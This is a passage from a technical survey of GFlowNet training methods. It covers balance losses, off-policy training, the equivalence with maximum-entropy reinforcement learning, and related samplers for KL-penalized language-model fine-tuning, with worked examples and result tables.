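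Subtrajectory balance had the largest advantage in hard cases. When Madan and colleagues lowered the background reward of the grid to 0.0001, trajectory balance missed some modes on every grid larger than 8 by 8, while subtrajectory balance still performed well. On fluorescent proteins of 237 amino acids, the 100 best samples had an average predicted reward of 1.18 with subtrajectory balance, 0.76 with trajectory balance and 0.30 with the local losses.

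Smaller differences between the losses deserve some caution. Both papers generated short antimicrobial proteins and measured variety as the average number of edits between pairs of the 100 best samples. Madan and colleagues report 42 for subtrajectory balance and 31 for trajectory balance, but *Trajectory balance* reports 18 for its own loss on the same task. The two papers give identical figures for the other methods they share, so something other than the choice of loss shifted the trajectory balance result by 13 edits, more than the 11 between the two losses.

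### Training on trajectories from elsewhere

Training is on-policy when the trajectories come from the current forward policy, and off-policy when they come from any other source. The balance losses allow both because the balance condition applies to each trajectory separately. The source only determines how much weight each squared residual gets in the average. If the network can represent an exact solution, that solution makes every residual zero, however the residuals are weighted. The only requirement is full support, meaning that every trajectory has some chance of appearing in training.

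The expected return and the reverse KL don't have this property, because they are averages over the policy's own outputs. Training on other trajectories without changing the objective requires multiplying each one's contribution by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the source. This weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so if each of 20 steps is 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the source, the weight is more than 3,000. A few trajectories can then dominate a batch. *Generative Flow Networks* notes that trajectory balance avoids this source of noise because it doesn't need importance weights.

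A simple way to explore is to choose a random allowed step with a small probability. Madan and colleagues do this by mixing a uniform policy into the forward policy. On the molecule task, Whitammer and colleagues also forced 10% of the trajectories to stop at a random length. Backward walks from known good objects can supply trajectories that the forward policy would almost never find. Replay stores objects from earlier in training and reuses them, so the network can learn more than once from a rare success. If a stored object can be reached by many routes, each backward walk from it can give a different trajectory.

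Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, measured what this adds. One task was to sample diagrams showing which variables influence which, in proportion to their probability given some data. With five variables there are about 29,000 diagrams, few enough to compute the target distribution exactly. They compared the sampler's distribution with the target using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match and treats both alike.

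| Training method | Mismatch, 4 variables | Mismatch, 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with importance weights | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Exploration almost eliminated the mismatch for trajectory balance, but the same exploration made it much worse for reverse KL. Off-policy trajectory balance also gave the best fit on molecules, where importance weights made reverse KL worse.

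However, the guarantee for off-policy training assumes a perfect fit. A real network has limited capacity and training time, so some residuals stay above zero, and the training data influence which ones. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that GFlowNets are sensitive to off-policy training and to training on a fixed dataset. Full support is also a weak requirement, because a training policy can meet it while giving some trajectories a probability of one in a billion, and those trajectories will probably never be sampled.

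### On its own samples, trajectory balance follows the reverse KL

On-policy trajectory balance and reverse KL have almost the same mismatch in the table, and this is no coincidence. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues prove that the average gradient of one is exactly twice that of the other. Assume that the backward policy is fixed, and write

c(τ) = log [P_F(τ) / (R(x) × P_B(τ | x))]

so that the trajectory balance residual is c(τ) + log Ẑ. The target probability of a trajectory is R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / Z, and the reverse KL between the sampler and this target is therefore

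KL = Σ P_F(τ) × [c(τ) + log Z]

where the sum runs over all trajectories. To find its gradient ∇ with respect to the parameters of the forward policy, we use the product rule and the identity ∇P_F = P_F × ∇log P_F:

∇KL = Σ P_F(τ) × [c(τ) + log Z] × ∇log P_F(τ) + Σ P_F(τ) × ∇c(τ)

Since the reward and the backward policy are fixed, ∇c(τ) equals ∇log P_F(τ). The average of ∇log P_F(τ) over the sampler's own trajectories is zero, because

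Σ P_F(τ) × ∇log P_F(τ) = Σ ∇P_F(τ) = ∇1 = 0

The last sum in ∇KL therefore vanishes, and so does the term with log Z, which is a constant times the same zero:

∇KL = Σ P_F(τ) × c(τ) × ∇log P_F(τ)

The trajectory balance loss for one trajectory is [c(τ) + log Ẑ]². Its gradient, with the trajectory held fixed as in the training loop, is 2 × [c(τ) + log Ẑ] × ∇log P_F(τ). Averaging this over the sampler's own trajectories gives

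2 × Σ P_F(τ) × c(τ) × ∇log P_F(τ) + 2 × log Ẑ × 0 = 2 × ∇KL

Squaring the residual therefore doesn't by itself prevent a sampler from missing modes. If the sampler never visits a mode, on-policy trajectory balance, like reverse KL, provides no training signal about it. Exploration can change this by supplying trajectories that the policy would not have produced.

The result covers only the KL between distributions over trajectories, which can be larger than the KL between distributions over finished objects when several trajectories lead to the same object. When the network also learns the backward policy, the equality still holds for each update of the forward policy, but trajectory balance trains the backward policy on a different objective. On a 128-by-128 grid with a learned backward policy, trajectory balance found all four modes and reproduced them more precisely than either KL did.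 *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) extends the gradient result to continuous objects.

### What the estimate of Z does

In on-policy training, the value of log Ẑ does not affect the average gradient of the forward policy. It acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from every score to reduce noise. In the {a,b} graph, a perfectly trained sampler has c(τ) = −log 4 for all four trajectories. With log Ẑ = log 4, every residual is zero and the sampler does not change. With log Ẑ = 0, every residual is −1.39, and each update makes the trajectories in the current batch more likely. These changes cancel on average, but any single batch moves the sampler away from the correct policy.

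Plain gradient descent makes log Ẑ a running average of −c(τ). On-policy, the mean of −c(τ) is log Z minus the reverse KL, so log Ẑ tends to be too low until the sampler fits its target well.

A wrong Ẑ does more harm in off-policy training. The average of ∇log P_F(τ) over trajectories drawn from another distribution is generally not zero, so the error no longer cancels. If Ẑ is too high, the error adds a term to the update that lowers the probability of all the training trajectories, including those that should become more likely.

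One alternative is to compute log Ẑ from each batch as the average of −c(τ) over its trajectories. This value minimizes the batch's loss, which then becomes the variance of c(τ) within the batch. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues identify this loss with the log-variance loss that Richter and colleagues proposed in 2020. The gradient is the same whether training treats the batch average as a constant or differentiates through it, because the deviations from the average sum to zero, which cancels the extra terms.

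Suppose a batch contains the two trajectories from the earlier example, one with probability 1/8 that ends at {a,b} and one with probability 3/8 that stops at {a}. Their values of c(τ) are −2.08 and −0.98. The average is −1.53, which corresponds to an Ẑ of 4.6. The residuals are −0.55 and 0.55, and the loss is their variance, 0.30. The target still minimizes the loss, even off-policy, because if c(τ) is the same for every trajectory, then P_F(τ) is a constant times R(x) × P_B(τ | x), and the constant must be 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to 1.

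*Trajectory balance* describes a related loss that compares two trajectories directly. Dividing one trajectory's balance condition by the other's removes Ẑ, leaving the difference between their values of c(τ). For a batch of two, the square of this difference is four times the variance.

A batch estimate removes a parameter that could lag behind the policy, but it is noisier than a running average. Each trajectory also influences its own baseline, which multiplies the average on-policy gradient by (B−1)/B for a batch of B trajectories. This halves the gradient for a batch of two but hardly matters for a batch of 64. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues found that a running average worked better in most of their grid experiments with KL losses. The result may differ for language models, where every prompt has its own Z and a learned estimate can be unstable.

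### Newer training methods

Recent work mostly keeps the balance conditions and changes the data or the updates. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) is an exception. It presents a family of losses for GFlowNets and language models, intended for both on-policy and off-policy data.

da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, return to detailed balance in order to make training cheaper. Building every training object from the empty start requires many runs of the network. Their method instead keeps a random walk over finished objects going from one update to the next. It takes an object partly apart, rebuilds it, and applies detailed balance to the steps involved. The saving grows with the length of the trajectories, and a trained network can still generate independent objects from scratch. Consecutive objects in the walk are similar, however, so a batch may contain less information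 than its size suggests. The method therefore restarts the walk when a standard statistical test indicates that this has become a problem. da Silva and colleagues report much faster training when building a trajectory costs more than scoring the result.

A different approach keeps the loss and the data but changes the size and direction of each update. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (Raykov and Veiga, 2026) uses the natural gradient, which limits how far each update moves the distribution over trajectories, whereas ordinary gradient descent limits how far it moves the parameters. If each state has its own parameters, the natural gradient divides the update at a state by how often the sampler visits it. A state visited 1% of the time contributes little to the average gradient, so its parameters would normally learn slowly, and the division compensates for that.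 Raykov and Veiga report that this can improve speed and fit, including on a real protein-signalling dataset. It can't help with states that the sampler never visits, so they describe exploration methods as complementary. One of these trains a second model to find regions where the sampler's error is high, and another trains a series of samplers, each on the reward that the earlier ones have missed.

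## Equivalence with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Training a GFlowNet is the same problem as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, also called soft or entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, if the backward policy stays fixed and the reward includes a correction for objects that can be reached by several routes. Two more specific results follow from this equivalence. Trajectory balance follows the gradient of the reverse KL when it is applied to samples from the model being trained, and subtrajectory balance on a tree is a loss that already existed in reinforcement learning.

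### The entropy bonus and soft values

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of the rewards along a trajectory. The maximum-entropy version adds a bonus for randomness at every state, so the policy maximizes the average over trajectories of

Σ [ρ(s→s′) + α × H(s)]

Here ρ(s→s′) is the reward for the step from s to s′, and α is the entropy weight. The policy moves from s to s′ with probability π(s′ | s), and H(s) is its entropy at s, the average of −log π(s′ | s). The entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same step from s, and log n if it chooses among n steps with equal probability.

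We can find the best policy by working backwards from the finished objects. The soft value V(s) is the highest total, bonuses included, that any policy can expect from s onwards. Taking the step to s′ and then acting optimally is worth Q(s→s′) = ρ(s→s′) + V(s′). At s, the policy has to maximize the average of Q plus α times its entropy. Some rearranging turns that sum into

α log Σ exp(Q(s→s′)/α) − α × KL

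where the KL is the reverse KL from the policy to a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). Only this term depends on the policy, and it is zero when the two agree. Therefore

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s→s′)/α)

π(s′ | s) = exp([Q(s→s′) − V(s)] / α)

For three outputs with scores of 5, 4 and 1 and α = 1, the soft value is 5.3, the sum of an average score of 4.7 and an entropy of 0.6. The policy picks the outputs with probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%, the same as the exponential target. As α approaches zero, the soft value approaches the highest score, and the probability of picking A, the output that scores 5, approaches 100%.

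### Exact on a tree, wrong on other graphs

Suppose α = 1 and the only reward is log R(x), given when the policy stops at x. In the log-probability of a trajectory, the soft value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The probability of the trajectory is then R(x)/exp(V(start)). On a tree, each object has one trajectory, so V(start) must be log Z and the policy samples in proportion to R(x).

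In the {a,b} graph, with rewards of 1 for {a}, 1 for {b} and 2 for {a,b}, the same calculation gives V({a,b}) = log 2 and V({a}) = V({b}) = log (1 + 2) = log 3. The start's value is log (3 + 3) = log 6, although Z is 4. Each trajectory's probability is its reward divided by 6. Two trajectories lead to {a,b}, so the policy makes the path-counting error and produces {a,b} 67% of the time.

Because of this error, *GFlowNet Foundations* concluded that the equivalence holds only for trees. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* that the error is harmless in one case, when every object has the same number of routes. The error then multiplies all the rewards by the same factor, which is absorbed into Z. For example, if the task is to set six variables in any order, every result has 720 routes.

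### The corrected reward

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, extended the equivalence to any graph without cycles. The policy receives log P_B(s | s′) for each construction step and log R(x) at the end, with an entropy weight of 1 and no discounting of later rewards. Since P_B is a probability, the reward for a construction step is never positive. It is zero when s′ has only one parent, so on a tree every construction step has zero reward.

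In the {a,b} graph with the uniform backward policy, the step from {a} to {a,b} has a reward of log 1/2. Its Q-value is log 1/2 + log 2 = 0, the same as for stopping at {a}. The table gives each state's soft value without and with the correction, for the same two backward policies.

| State | No correction | Uniform backward policy | b last 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | log 2 | log 2 | log 2 |
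| {a} | log 3 | log 2 | log 2.5 |
| {b} | log 3 | log 2 | log 1.5 |
| Start | log 6 | log 4 | log 4 |

In the last two columns, every soft value is the log of the flow through that state. The proof for other graphs works backwards in the same way. If V(s′) = log F(s′) for every child of s, then

Q(s→s′) = log P_B(s | s′) + log F(s′) = log F(s→s′)

by the definition of the backward policy. V(s) is the log of the sum of these flows, which is log F(s), and the optimal policy is F(s→s′)/F(s), the GFlowNet's forward policy.

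Deleu and colleagues generalized the result in two ways. First, the correction only has to add up to the right total over the whole trajectory, so a designer can spread it over the steps differently, or give part of the score early when unfinished objects already have scores. Second, the entropy weight α can take any value. If the rewards along each trajectory add up to r(x) + α log P_B(τ | x), the policy samples in proportion to exp(r(x)/α), so α is the inverse of β.

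The correction must be multiplied by α. With α = 1/2 and a final reward of log R(x), the target is proportional to R(x)², which gives {a,b} a probability of 67%. If the correction isn't halved, the policy produces {a,b} only 50% of the time. Tiapkin and colleagues use this sensitivity to explain the poor results of reinforcement learning in the first GFlowNet paper. PPO had an entropy weight below 1, soft actor-critic's weight changed during training, and neither received intermediate rewards, so those experiments didn't test soft reinforcement learning with the correction.

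Tiapkin and colleagues also prove that the expected total for any policy, optimal or not, is log Z minus the reverse KL between its trajectories and the target's. A policy whose expected total is close to the maximum is therefore guaranteed a small KL for the finished objects too. However, even a small shortfall can matter. The policy that produces {a,b} 67% of the time has an expected total of 1.33 under the corrected reward, compared with a maximum of 1.39.

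### The balance losses under other names

Path consistency learning is a 2017 method that trains a policy and a soft value together. For any stretch of a trajectory, it adds the rewards collected to the value at the end, subtracts α times the sum of the steps' log-probabilities, and squares the difference between the value at the start and this result. Substituting α log F(s) for V(s) and the corrected reward for ρ makes that difference equal to α times the subtrajectory balance residual, so the two losses differ only by a constant factor of α².

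Soft Q-learning, also from 2017, uses a loss defined on single steps. A network predicts Q for every available step, and the loss is the squared gap between Q(s→s′) and ρ(s→s′) + V(s′). If the network outputs the state's value and the policy separately instead of Q, the loss becomes the detailed balance loss.

| GFlowNet loss | Counterpart in soft reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Subtrajectory balance | Path consistency learning |
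| Trajectory balance | Path consistency learning on complete trajectories; on-policy, also policy gradient with log Ẑ as the baseline |
| Detailed balance | Soft Q-learning |
| Forward-looking detailed balance, for objects that earn part of their score before completion | Soft Q-learning with intermediate rewards |
| Modified detailed balance, for graphs where every state is a valid output | Soft Q-learning with a network that outputs only the policy |

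The table has no row for flow matching. Temporal-difference learning inspired flow matching, but Tiapkin and colleagues don't derive it from a soft reinforcement learning algorithm. Conversely, Deleu and colleagues know of no GFlowNet version of soft actor-critic.

Deleu and colleagues tested the pairs on three kinds of problem. The largest was sampling evolutionary trees for a group of species, favouring trees that need few mutations. On six datasets, they used 1,000 random trees to measure the correlation between a tree's score and the log of its probability under the sampler. This correlation would be 1 for a perfect sampler.

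| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 3 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Path consistency learning | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Detailed balance | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Soft Q-learning | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Equivalent methods never differed by more than 0.045 on any dataset, while trajectory balance and detailed balance differed by up to 0.28. Whether a loss covered a single step or a complete trajectory therefore mattered much more than which field it came from. Neither kind of loss is always better. Trajectory balance and path consistency learning gave the best fit on small problems with six variables. On the evolutionary trees, detailed balance also had the advantage of intermediate rewards, because every partial tree already has a mutation count.

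### Training samplers with soft Q-learning

Tiapkin and colleagues trained samplers with soft DQN, a standard neural-network version of soft Q-learning, and with Munchausen DQN, a variant that also discourages large changes to the policy between updates. The variant's extra term weakens the entropy bonus, so they raised the entropy weight to about 1.18 to keep the effective weight at 1. They kept the backward policy uniform and compared Munchausen DQN with trajectory balance, detailed balance and subtrajectory balance on three tasks.

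The first experiment used the grid with rewarded regions near its corners, in two and four dimensions, with a background reward of 0.001. Each method trained on a million trajectories, with three runs per setting. Munchausen DQN approached the target fastest when all methods used the uniform backward policy. When the other methods could learn their backward policies, subtrajectory balance sometimes did better than Munchausen DQN, but trajectory balance and detailed balance were still slower. With a background reward of 0.0001, trajectory balance failed to converge in most cases.

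Munchausen DQN may have led because it had a replay buffer here and the balance losses did not. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore also tried soft DQN without the buffer and with a plain squared loss. This simplified version converged faster than the full versions on the smaller two-dimensional grids but fell behind them in four dimensions. The objective seems to work well on its own, though the buffer helps on harder grids.

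The second task was to build molecules from fragments, using the same proxy for binding to one protein as the first GFlowNet paper. The sampler had between 100 and 2,000 actions in each state. Tiapkin and colleagues raised the proxy reward to powers of 4, 8, 10 and 16, and tried four learning rates for each. Munchausen DQN matched the target better than trajectory balance and detailed balance did. It did about as well as subtrajectory balance, except at a power of 4, where it did slightly worse. At a power of 10, the only one for which they counted modes, it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than the other methods. Tiapkin and colleagues took the correlations for the balance losses from Madan and colleagues' paper rather than running those methods again, so small differences may come from differences in implementation.

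The third task used 120-bit strings and rewarded a string for being close to one of 60 target strings. The sampler could fill in words of 2 to 10 bits in any order, so it could reach each string by many routes. Munchausen DQN fitted the target distribution at least as well as the balance losses at every word length except 6 bits, where subtrajectory balance did better. With 8-bit words, it generated strings close to about as many of the targets as trajectory and subtrajectory balance did, and to more than detailed balance did.

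These results support the claim that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the corrected reward is competitive with the specialized losses. They don't show that it is better in general, and subtrajectory balance was close to it or ahead in several settings.

The equivalence also lets researchers use other reinforcement learning tools with GFlowNets. *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) adds a search that looks several steps ahead and uses the soft values of the states it reaches to improve the estimate for the current step. The search doesn't evaluate the reward, which helps when scoring is slow or expensive. On bit strings, adding the search to a trained soft DQN improved the fit in all four settings and beat subtrajectory balance in three. However, the search runs the network more times for each sample, which loses some of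 the speed of an amortized sampler.

### Language models with a KL penalty

The usual objective for fine-tuning a language model is the expected score minus 1/β times the KL from the policy to the reference model. Its optimum follows from the same rearrangement that gives the soft values. Write π(x) for the probability that the fine-tuned model produces the output x, and ref(x) for the reference model's probability. The objective is

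Σ π(x) r(x) − (1/β) Σ π(x) log [π(x)/ref(x)]

Since r(x) = (1/β) log exp(βr(x)), both sums fit under one logarithm:

(1/β) Σ π(x) log [ref(x) exp(βr(x)) / π(x)]

Now define Z as the sum of ref(x) exp(βr(x)) over all outputs, and the target as

π*(x) = ref(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z

The objective then equals (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π, π*)]. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when π = π*, where the KL is zero. That distribution may still not be varied enough to be useful.

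Text written from left to right forms a tree, so the correction is zero and this is also the optimum of a GFlowNet with R(x) = ref(x) exp(βr(x)). On-policy trajectory balance follows the gradient of this same KL, so training with plain policy gradient and a KL penalty is, on average, equivalent to training a GFlowNet.

The soft values also show how the optimal model chooses each token, the word or word fragment it adds at one step. Let W(s) be the average of exp(βr(x)) over the reference model's completions of a partial text s. The optimal probability of the next token t is the reference probability multiplied by W(s followed by t)/W(s). If the reference model picks one token 90% of the time and another 10%, but W is nine times as high after the second, the optimal model picks each token half the time.

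W averages the exponential of the score, so a few excellent completions can outweigh many poor ones. Suppose β = 1 and 1% of the completions after a token score 10, while the rest score 0. The average score is only 0.1, but log W is 5.4, the same as if every completion scored 5.4. This optimism makes sense because the model generates the remaining tokens and can favor the high-scoring 1%, with a KL penalty of about log 100, or 4.6. The optimism would be a mistake if the remaining tokens were left to chance.

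### What the equivalence requires

The theorems also assume that each action leads to a known next state. This is true of adding a fragment or a word, but not of running an experiment with a random outcome. According to Deleu and colleagues, there is no agreed way to guarantee the existence of a policy that samples in proportion to reward when outcomes are random and objects can be reached by several routes. Cycles are less of a problem, because Morozov and colleagues extended the equivalence to graphs with cycles in 2025.

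The most restrictive condition in practice is that the backward policy must stay fixed. GFlowNets often train faster with a learned backward policy, but the corrected reward depends on that policy, so updating it changes the reward that the forward policy is learning to maximize. Tiapkin and colleagues trained the backward policy on the Munchausen DQN loss anyway, and training was no faster in the grid experiments.

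*Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) proposes alternating between updates to the backward and forward policies. The method first adjusts the backward policy to make the forward policy's recent trajectories more likely, then recomputes the rewards and takes a soft reinforcement learning step. If the sampler currently reaches {a,b} through {a} three-quarters of the time, the backward probability of {a} moves from 1/2 towards 3/4, which reduces the penalty on that route. The target for the finished sets stays the same. Gritsaev and colleagues report faster convergence in complex environments. Their method goes beyond the equivalence, because each theorem covers only one fixed backward policy at a time.

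### Special case or separate contribution

Deleu and colleagues describe GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as "one and the same, up to a correction of the reward function." They have a good case. Path consistency learning and soft Q-learning are several years older than trajectory and detailed balance, and the corrected reward turns one set of losses into the other exactly. The equivalence also explains why the balance losses compare logarithms of flows, since soft values are logarithms of flows. Earlier papers had justified this choice only as a numerical convenience.

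The case for treating GFlowNets as a separate contribution rests on the log P_B term added to the reward, where P_B is the backward policy. Standard soft reinforcement learning matches a distribution over trajectories, but a chemist wants a distribution over molecules, whatever order the sampler assembles them in. The backward policy makes this possible. GFlowNets are a special case of soft reinforcement learning once the reward contains log P_B, but that term came from GFlowNet research. Learning the backward policy also remains outside the equivalence.

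Credit for the connection is in dispute. In *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result by making the reward for each step depend on the current policy, so that the expected total is a KL to minimize. In a note on the first page, they write that the paper was originally submitted on September 23, 2023, and made public on October 13, and that closely related results appeared afterwards. Deleu and colleagues credit Tiapkin and colleagues with being the first to apply the correction at each step. The two methods differ in emphasis, and Niu and colleagues use theirs to adapt trust-region methods, which limit how much the policy changes in one update. On a 256-by-256 grid, their methods fitted the target much better than the balance losses. On a 128-by-128 grid, they ended about level with trajectory balance but got there faster.

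The importance of the distinction depends on the graph. For molecules and sets, a soft reinforcement learning algorithm without the correction samples from the wrong distribution, so the GFlowNet contribution is essential. A language model that generates text from left to right needs no correction, so any advantage of GFlowNets must come from training, such as the ability to learn off-policy without importance weights. Path consistency learning already had that ability in 2017.

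## Other learned samplers for the same target, and the choice of divergence

GFlowNets are one of several ways to draw from a target distribution without knowing Z. Monte Carlo methods require no training, and researchers working on language models and image generators have developed other learned samplers. These methods measure the mismatch with the target in different ways, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about whether the choice of measure explains the loss of modes.

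### Monte Carlo methods search again for every prompt

If a verifier passes or fails each answer, the simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference model until one passes. This takes 1/Z draws on average, or 100 if 1% of answers pass. Markov chain Monte Carlo works better when passing answers are rare, because it modifies an output that is already fairly good. However, its consecutive samples resemble each other, and every new prompt requires a new chain.

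Sequential Monte Carlo suits text better. It builds many partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. At intervals it weights each particle, copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. Suppose 50 of 100 particles begin with an opening whose completions have an average reward of 0.9, and the other 50 begin with one whose completions average 0.1. After resampling, about 90 particles continue from the better opening.

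The reward usually exists only for finished outputs. Without an estimate for unfinished ones, every particle has the same weight until the end, so the method amounts to drawing 100 complete answers and choosing among them.

| Method | What it learns | Divergence | Samples it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional policy gradients | The language model itself | Forward KL at first, later others | Its own outputs, reweighted |
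| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | The value of partial outputs | Forward KL at every length | Approximate samples from the target, and samples from the current guided model |
| Relative trajectory balance | A fine-tuned diffusion model and Z | Squared log-ratio; reverse KL gradient on its own samples | Trajectories from any source with full support |

### Twist functions value unfinished text

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained a network to supply the missing estimate, called a twist function. The ideal twist for a partial text is the average of exp(βr(x)) over the reference model's completions of that text. The same average determines the optimal next token under a KL penalty.

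Their training method raises the twist on partial texts cut from approximate samples of the target, and lowers it on partial texts that the current twist makes likely. This minimizes the forward KL from the target to the guided model at every length. The approximate target samples can come from sequential Monte Carlo itself, so a poor twist early in training produces poor training data.

The language model stays unchanged. With a perfect twist, one particle would be enough, because each token could be chosen correctly the first time. If the twist is imperfect, weighting and resampling correct the errors as the number of particles grows. A user can therefore improve accuracy by using more computation at generation time, which an amortized sampler doesn't offer.

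### Distributional policy gradients reweight the model's own text

Khalifa and colleagues (2021) trained the language model itself to match a target by minimizing the forward KL. That requires outputs from the target, which the method can't yet draw. It therefore draws from the model being trained, q, and corrects for the difference from the target, p. The update raises the log-probability of each output with weight

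p(x)/q(x) − 1

An output with probability 10% under the target and 2% under the model gets a weight of 0.10/0.02 − 1 = 4, where the −1 is a baseline. Computing the target probability p requires an estimate of the normalizing constant Z.

Go and colleagues (2023) extended the method to a wide family of divergences, and only the weight changes from one divergence to another. For reverse KL, the weight is log(p(x)/q(x)), or 1.6 in the example. Korbak and colleagues (2022) had already shown that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes this reverse KL.

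Kruszewski and colleagues use a parameter that moves smoothly between the two directions. At the halfway setting, the weight in the example is 2.5. They cap large weights so that a single rare output can't dominate a batch. If all the samples come from the frozen reference model instead, the forward-KL version reduces to ordinary training on the answers that passed.

### Relative trajectory balance and the estimate of Z

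A diffusion model can reach the same image through many sequences of denoising steps, so the probability of an image is a sum that nobody can compute exactly. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, avoid this sum by comparing two models on the same trajectory. Their relative trajectory balance condition is

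Ẑ × P_new(τ) = exp(βr(x)) × P_old(τ)

where P_old is the original model and P_new the fine-tuned one. Adding this up over all trajectories that end at x gives the right probability for the image: its original probability times exp(βr(x)), divided by Z. The loss is the squared log-ratio of the two sides. Like trajectory balance, it allows off-policy training and follows the reverse KL gradient on the model's own samples.

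For text, which has one trajectory per output, this is the trajectory balance loss with the reference model included in the reward. However, each prompt has its own Z. FlowRL, a method for training language models to reason, learns an estimate of Z alongside the policy. *DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates Z beforehand and then freezes it.

They use importance sampling. A stronger model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the estimate of Z is the average of

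ref(x)/strong(x) × exp(βr(x))

where ref(x) and strong(x) are the probabilities of the answer under the reference model and the stronger one. A small network then learns to predict log Z from the prompt, which smooths the noisy estimates. The trained policy never affects this network, so its accuracy can be checked separately.

Wang and colleagues compared the result with FlowRL and two reward maximizers, GRPO and GSPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's average. GSPO is a variant that computes probability ratios over complete answers. The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

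| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.4% | 29.7% |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 49.4% |
| GSPO | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| FlowRL | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| DISA | 33.5% | 65.5% |

DISA's lead over FlowRL is small. On the 2024 AIME benchmark, DISA scores 67.1% and FlowRL 66.7%, a difference of one answer out of 240. Theory predicts a small difference, since Wang and colleagues prove that an error in Ẑ that depends only on the prompt leaves the target a stationary point of on-policy training. The two maximizers differ by 13 points on the second model, far more than the two ways of finding Z differ.

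The proportional methods kept more variety. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, the range of strategies each method used on AIME problems. DISA scored 3.72, FlowRL 3.40 and the two maximizers about 3.0.

### Same minimum, different path

FlowRL and DISA have proportional targets, but when trained on their own samples, they still follow the reverse-KL gradient. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that FlowRL can therefore still drop modes, and they propose matching the target within each group of sampled answers. Kruszewski and colleagues make a related argument about pass-or-fail rewards. As β grows, the target approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to correct answers, so it loses no correct answer. But in the reverse-KL update, β multiplies only the reward, and the term that protects rare answers stays the same size. At β = 100, before any baseline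 is subtracted, a correct answer that is 50 times too common still gets a weight of 100 − 3.9, and one that is 50 times too rare gets 100 + 3.9.

As described earlier, GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible model reaches the same minimum with either divergence. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example. If the reward is the suitably scaled log-ratio between a two-peaked target and the reference model, the exact optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning is the full target, with both peaks.

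A small calculation shows that both sides can be right. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, "left" and "right", and the target gives each 50%. The model has one parameter, the log-odds of "right", which determines how often it produces that answer. Both KL divergences are zero at 50% and positive everywhere else. The table shows roughly how many exact gradient steps of size 0.1 it takes for the probability of "right" to reach 40%.

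| Starting share of right | Steps, forward KL | Steps, reverse KL | Batches of 8 without right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 95 | 43% |
| 1% | 125 | 355 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 220 | 12,500 | 99.9% |

Neither divergence has a minimum at which the answer "right" is missing, but reverse KL recovers a nearly lost answer very slowly. The size of its gradient with respect to the log-odds shrinks almost in proportion to the answer's probability. At a probability of 1%, it is 0.045, compared with 0.49 for forward KL. If training with reverse KL stopped after 1,000 steps, the sampler would appear to have settled on one mode, even though it was still moving toward covering both.

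The last column shows why switching to forward KL may not help. When right answers have a 1% share, forward KL gives them a weight of 49, but only one sample in a hundred receives that weight. If a batch contains no right answers, a loss computed from it can't directly raise their probability, whichever divergence it uses. Capping the weight at 10 to control the noise would reduce the average forward pull from 0.49 to about 0.10.

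Limited model capacity is a separate cause, and the mode-seeking and mass-covering labels do apply in that case. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that expressive models such as diffusion models may reduce this difference, but that the two objectives can still perform differently in practice.

Sampling noise can also destroy variety, even when the divergence does not. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, study a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with the same reward for every answer. The average update is zero, but they prove that expected entropy still falls, under a condition on the shape of the entropy. In the two-answer example, suppose the model starts at 50/50 and in each round draws eight samples and adopts their proportions, so an answer missing from one batch never returns. After ten rounds,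 the expected chance that two new samples differ has fallen from 50% to 13%.

The source of the samples also matters near the target. Huang and colleagues compare a student model trained on its teacher's answers, which minimizes forward KL, with one trained on its own answers, which minimizes reverse KL. When student and teacher agree, every reverse-KL weight is log 1, so the update is zero for any batch. Training on the teacher's answers still changes the student, because the mix of answers in a batch varies by chance. A batch of eight might contain "right" six times and "left" twice. Far from the target, training on the student's own answers can be the worse choice, because answers with very low probability under the teacher produce extreme log-ratios.

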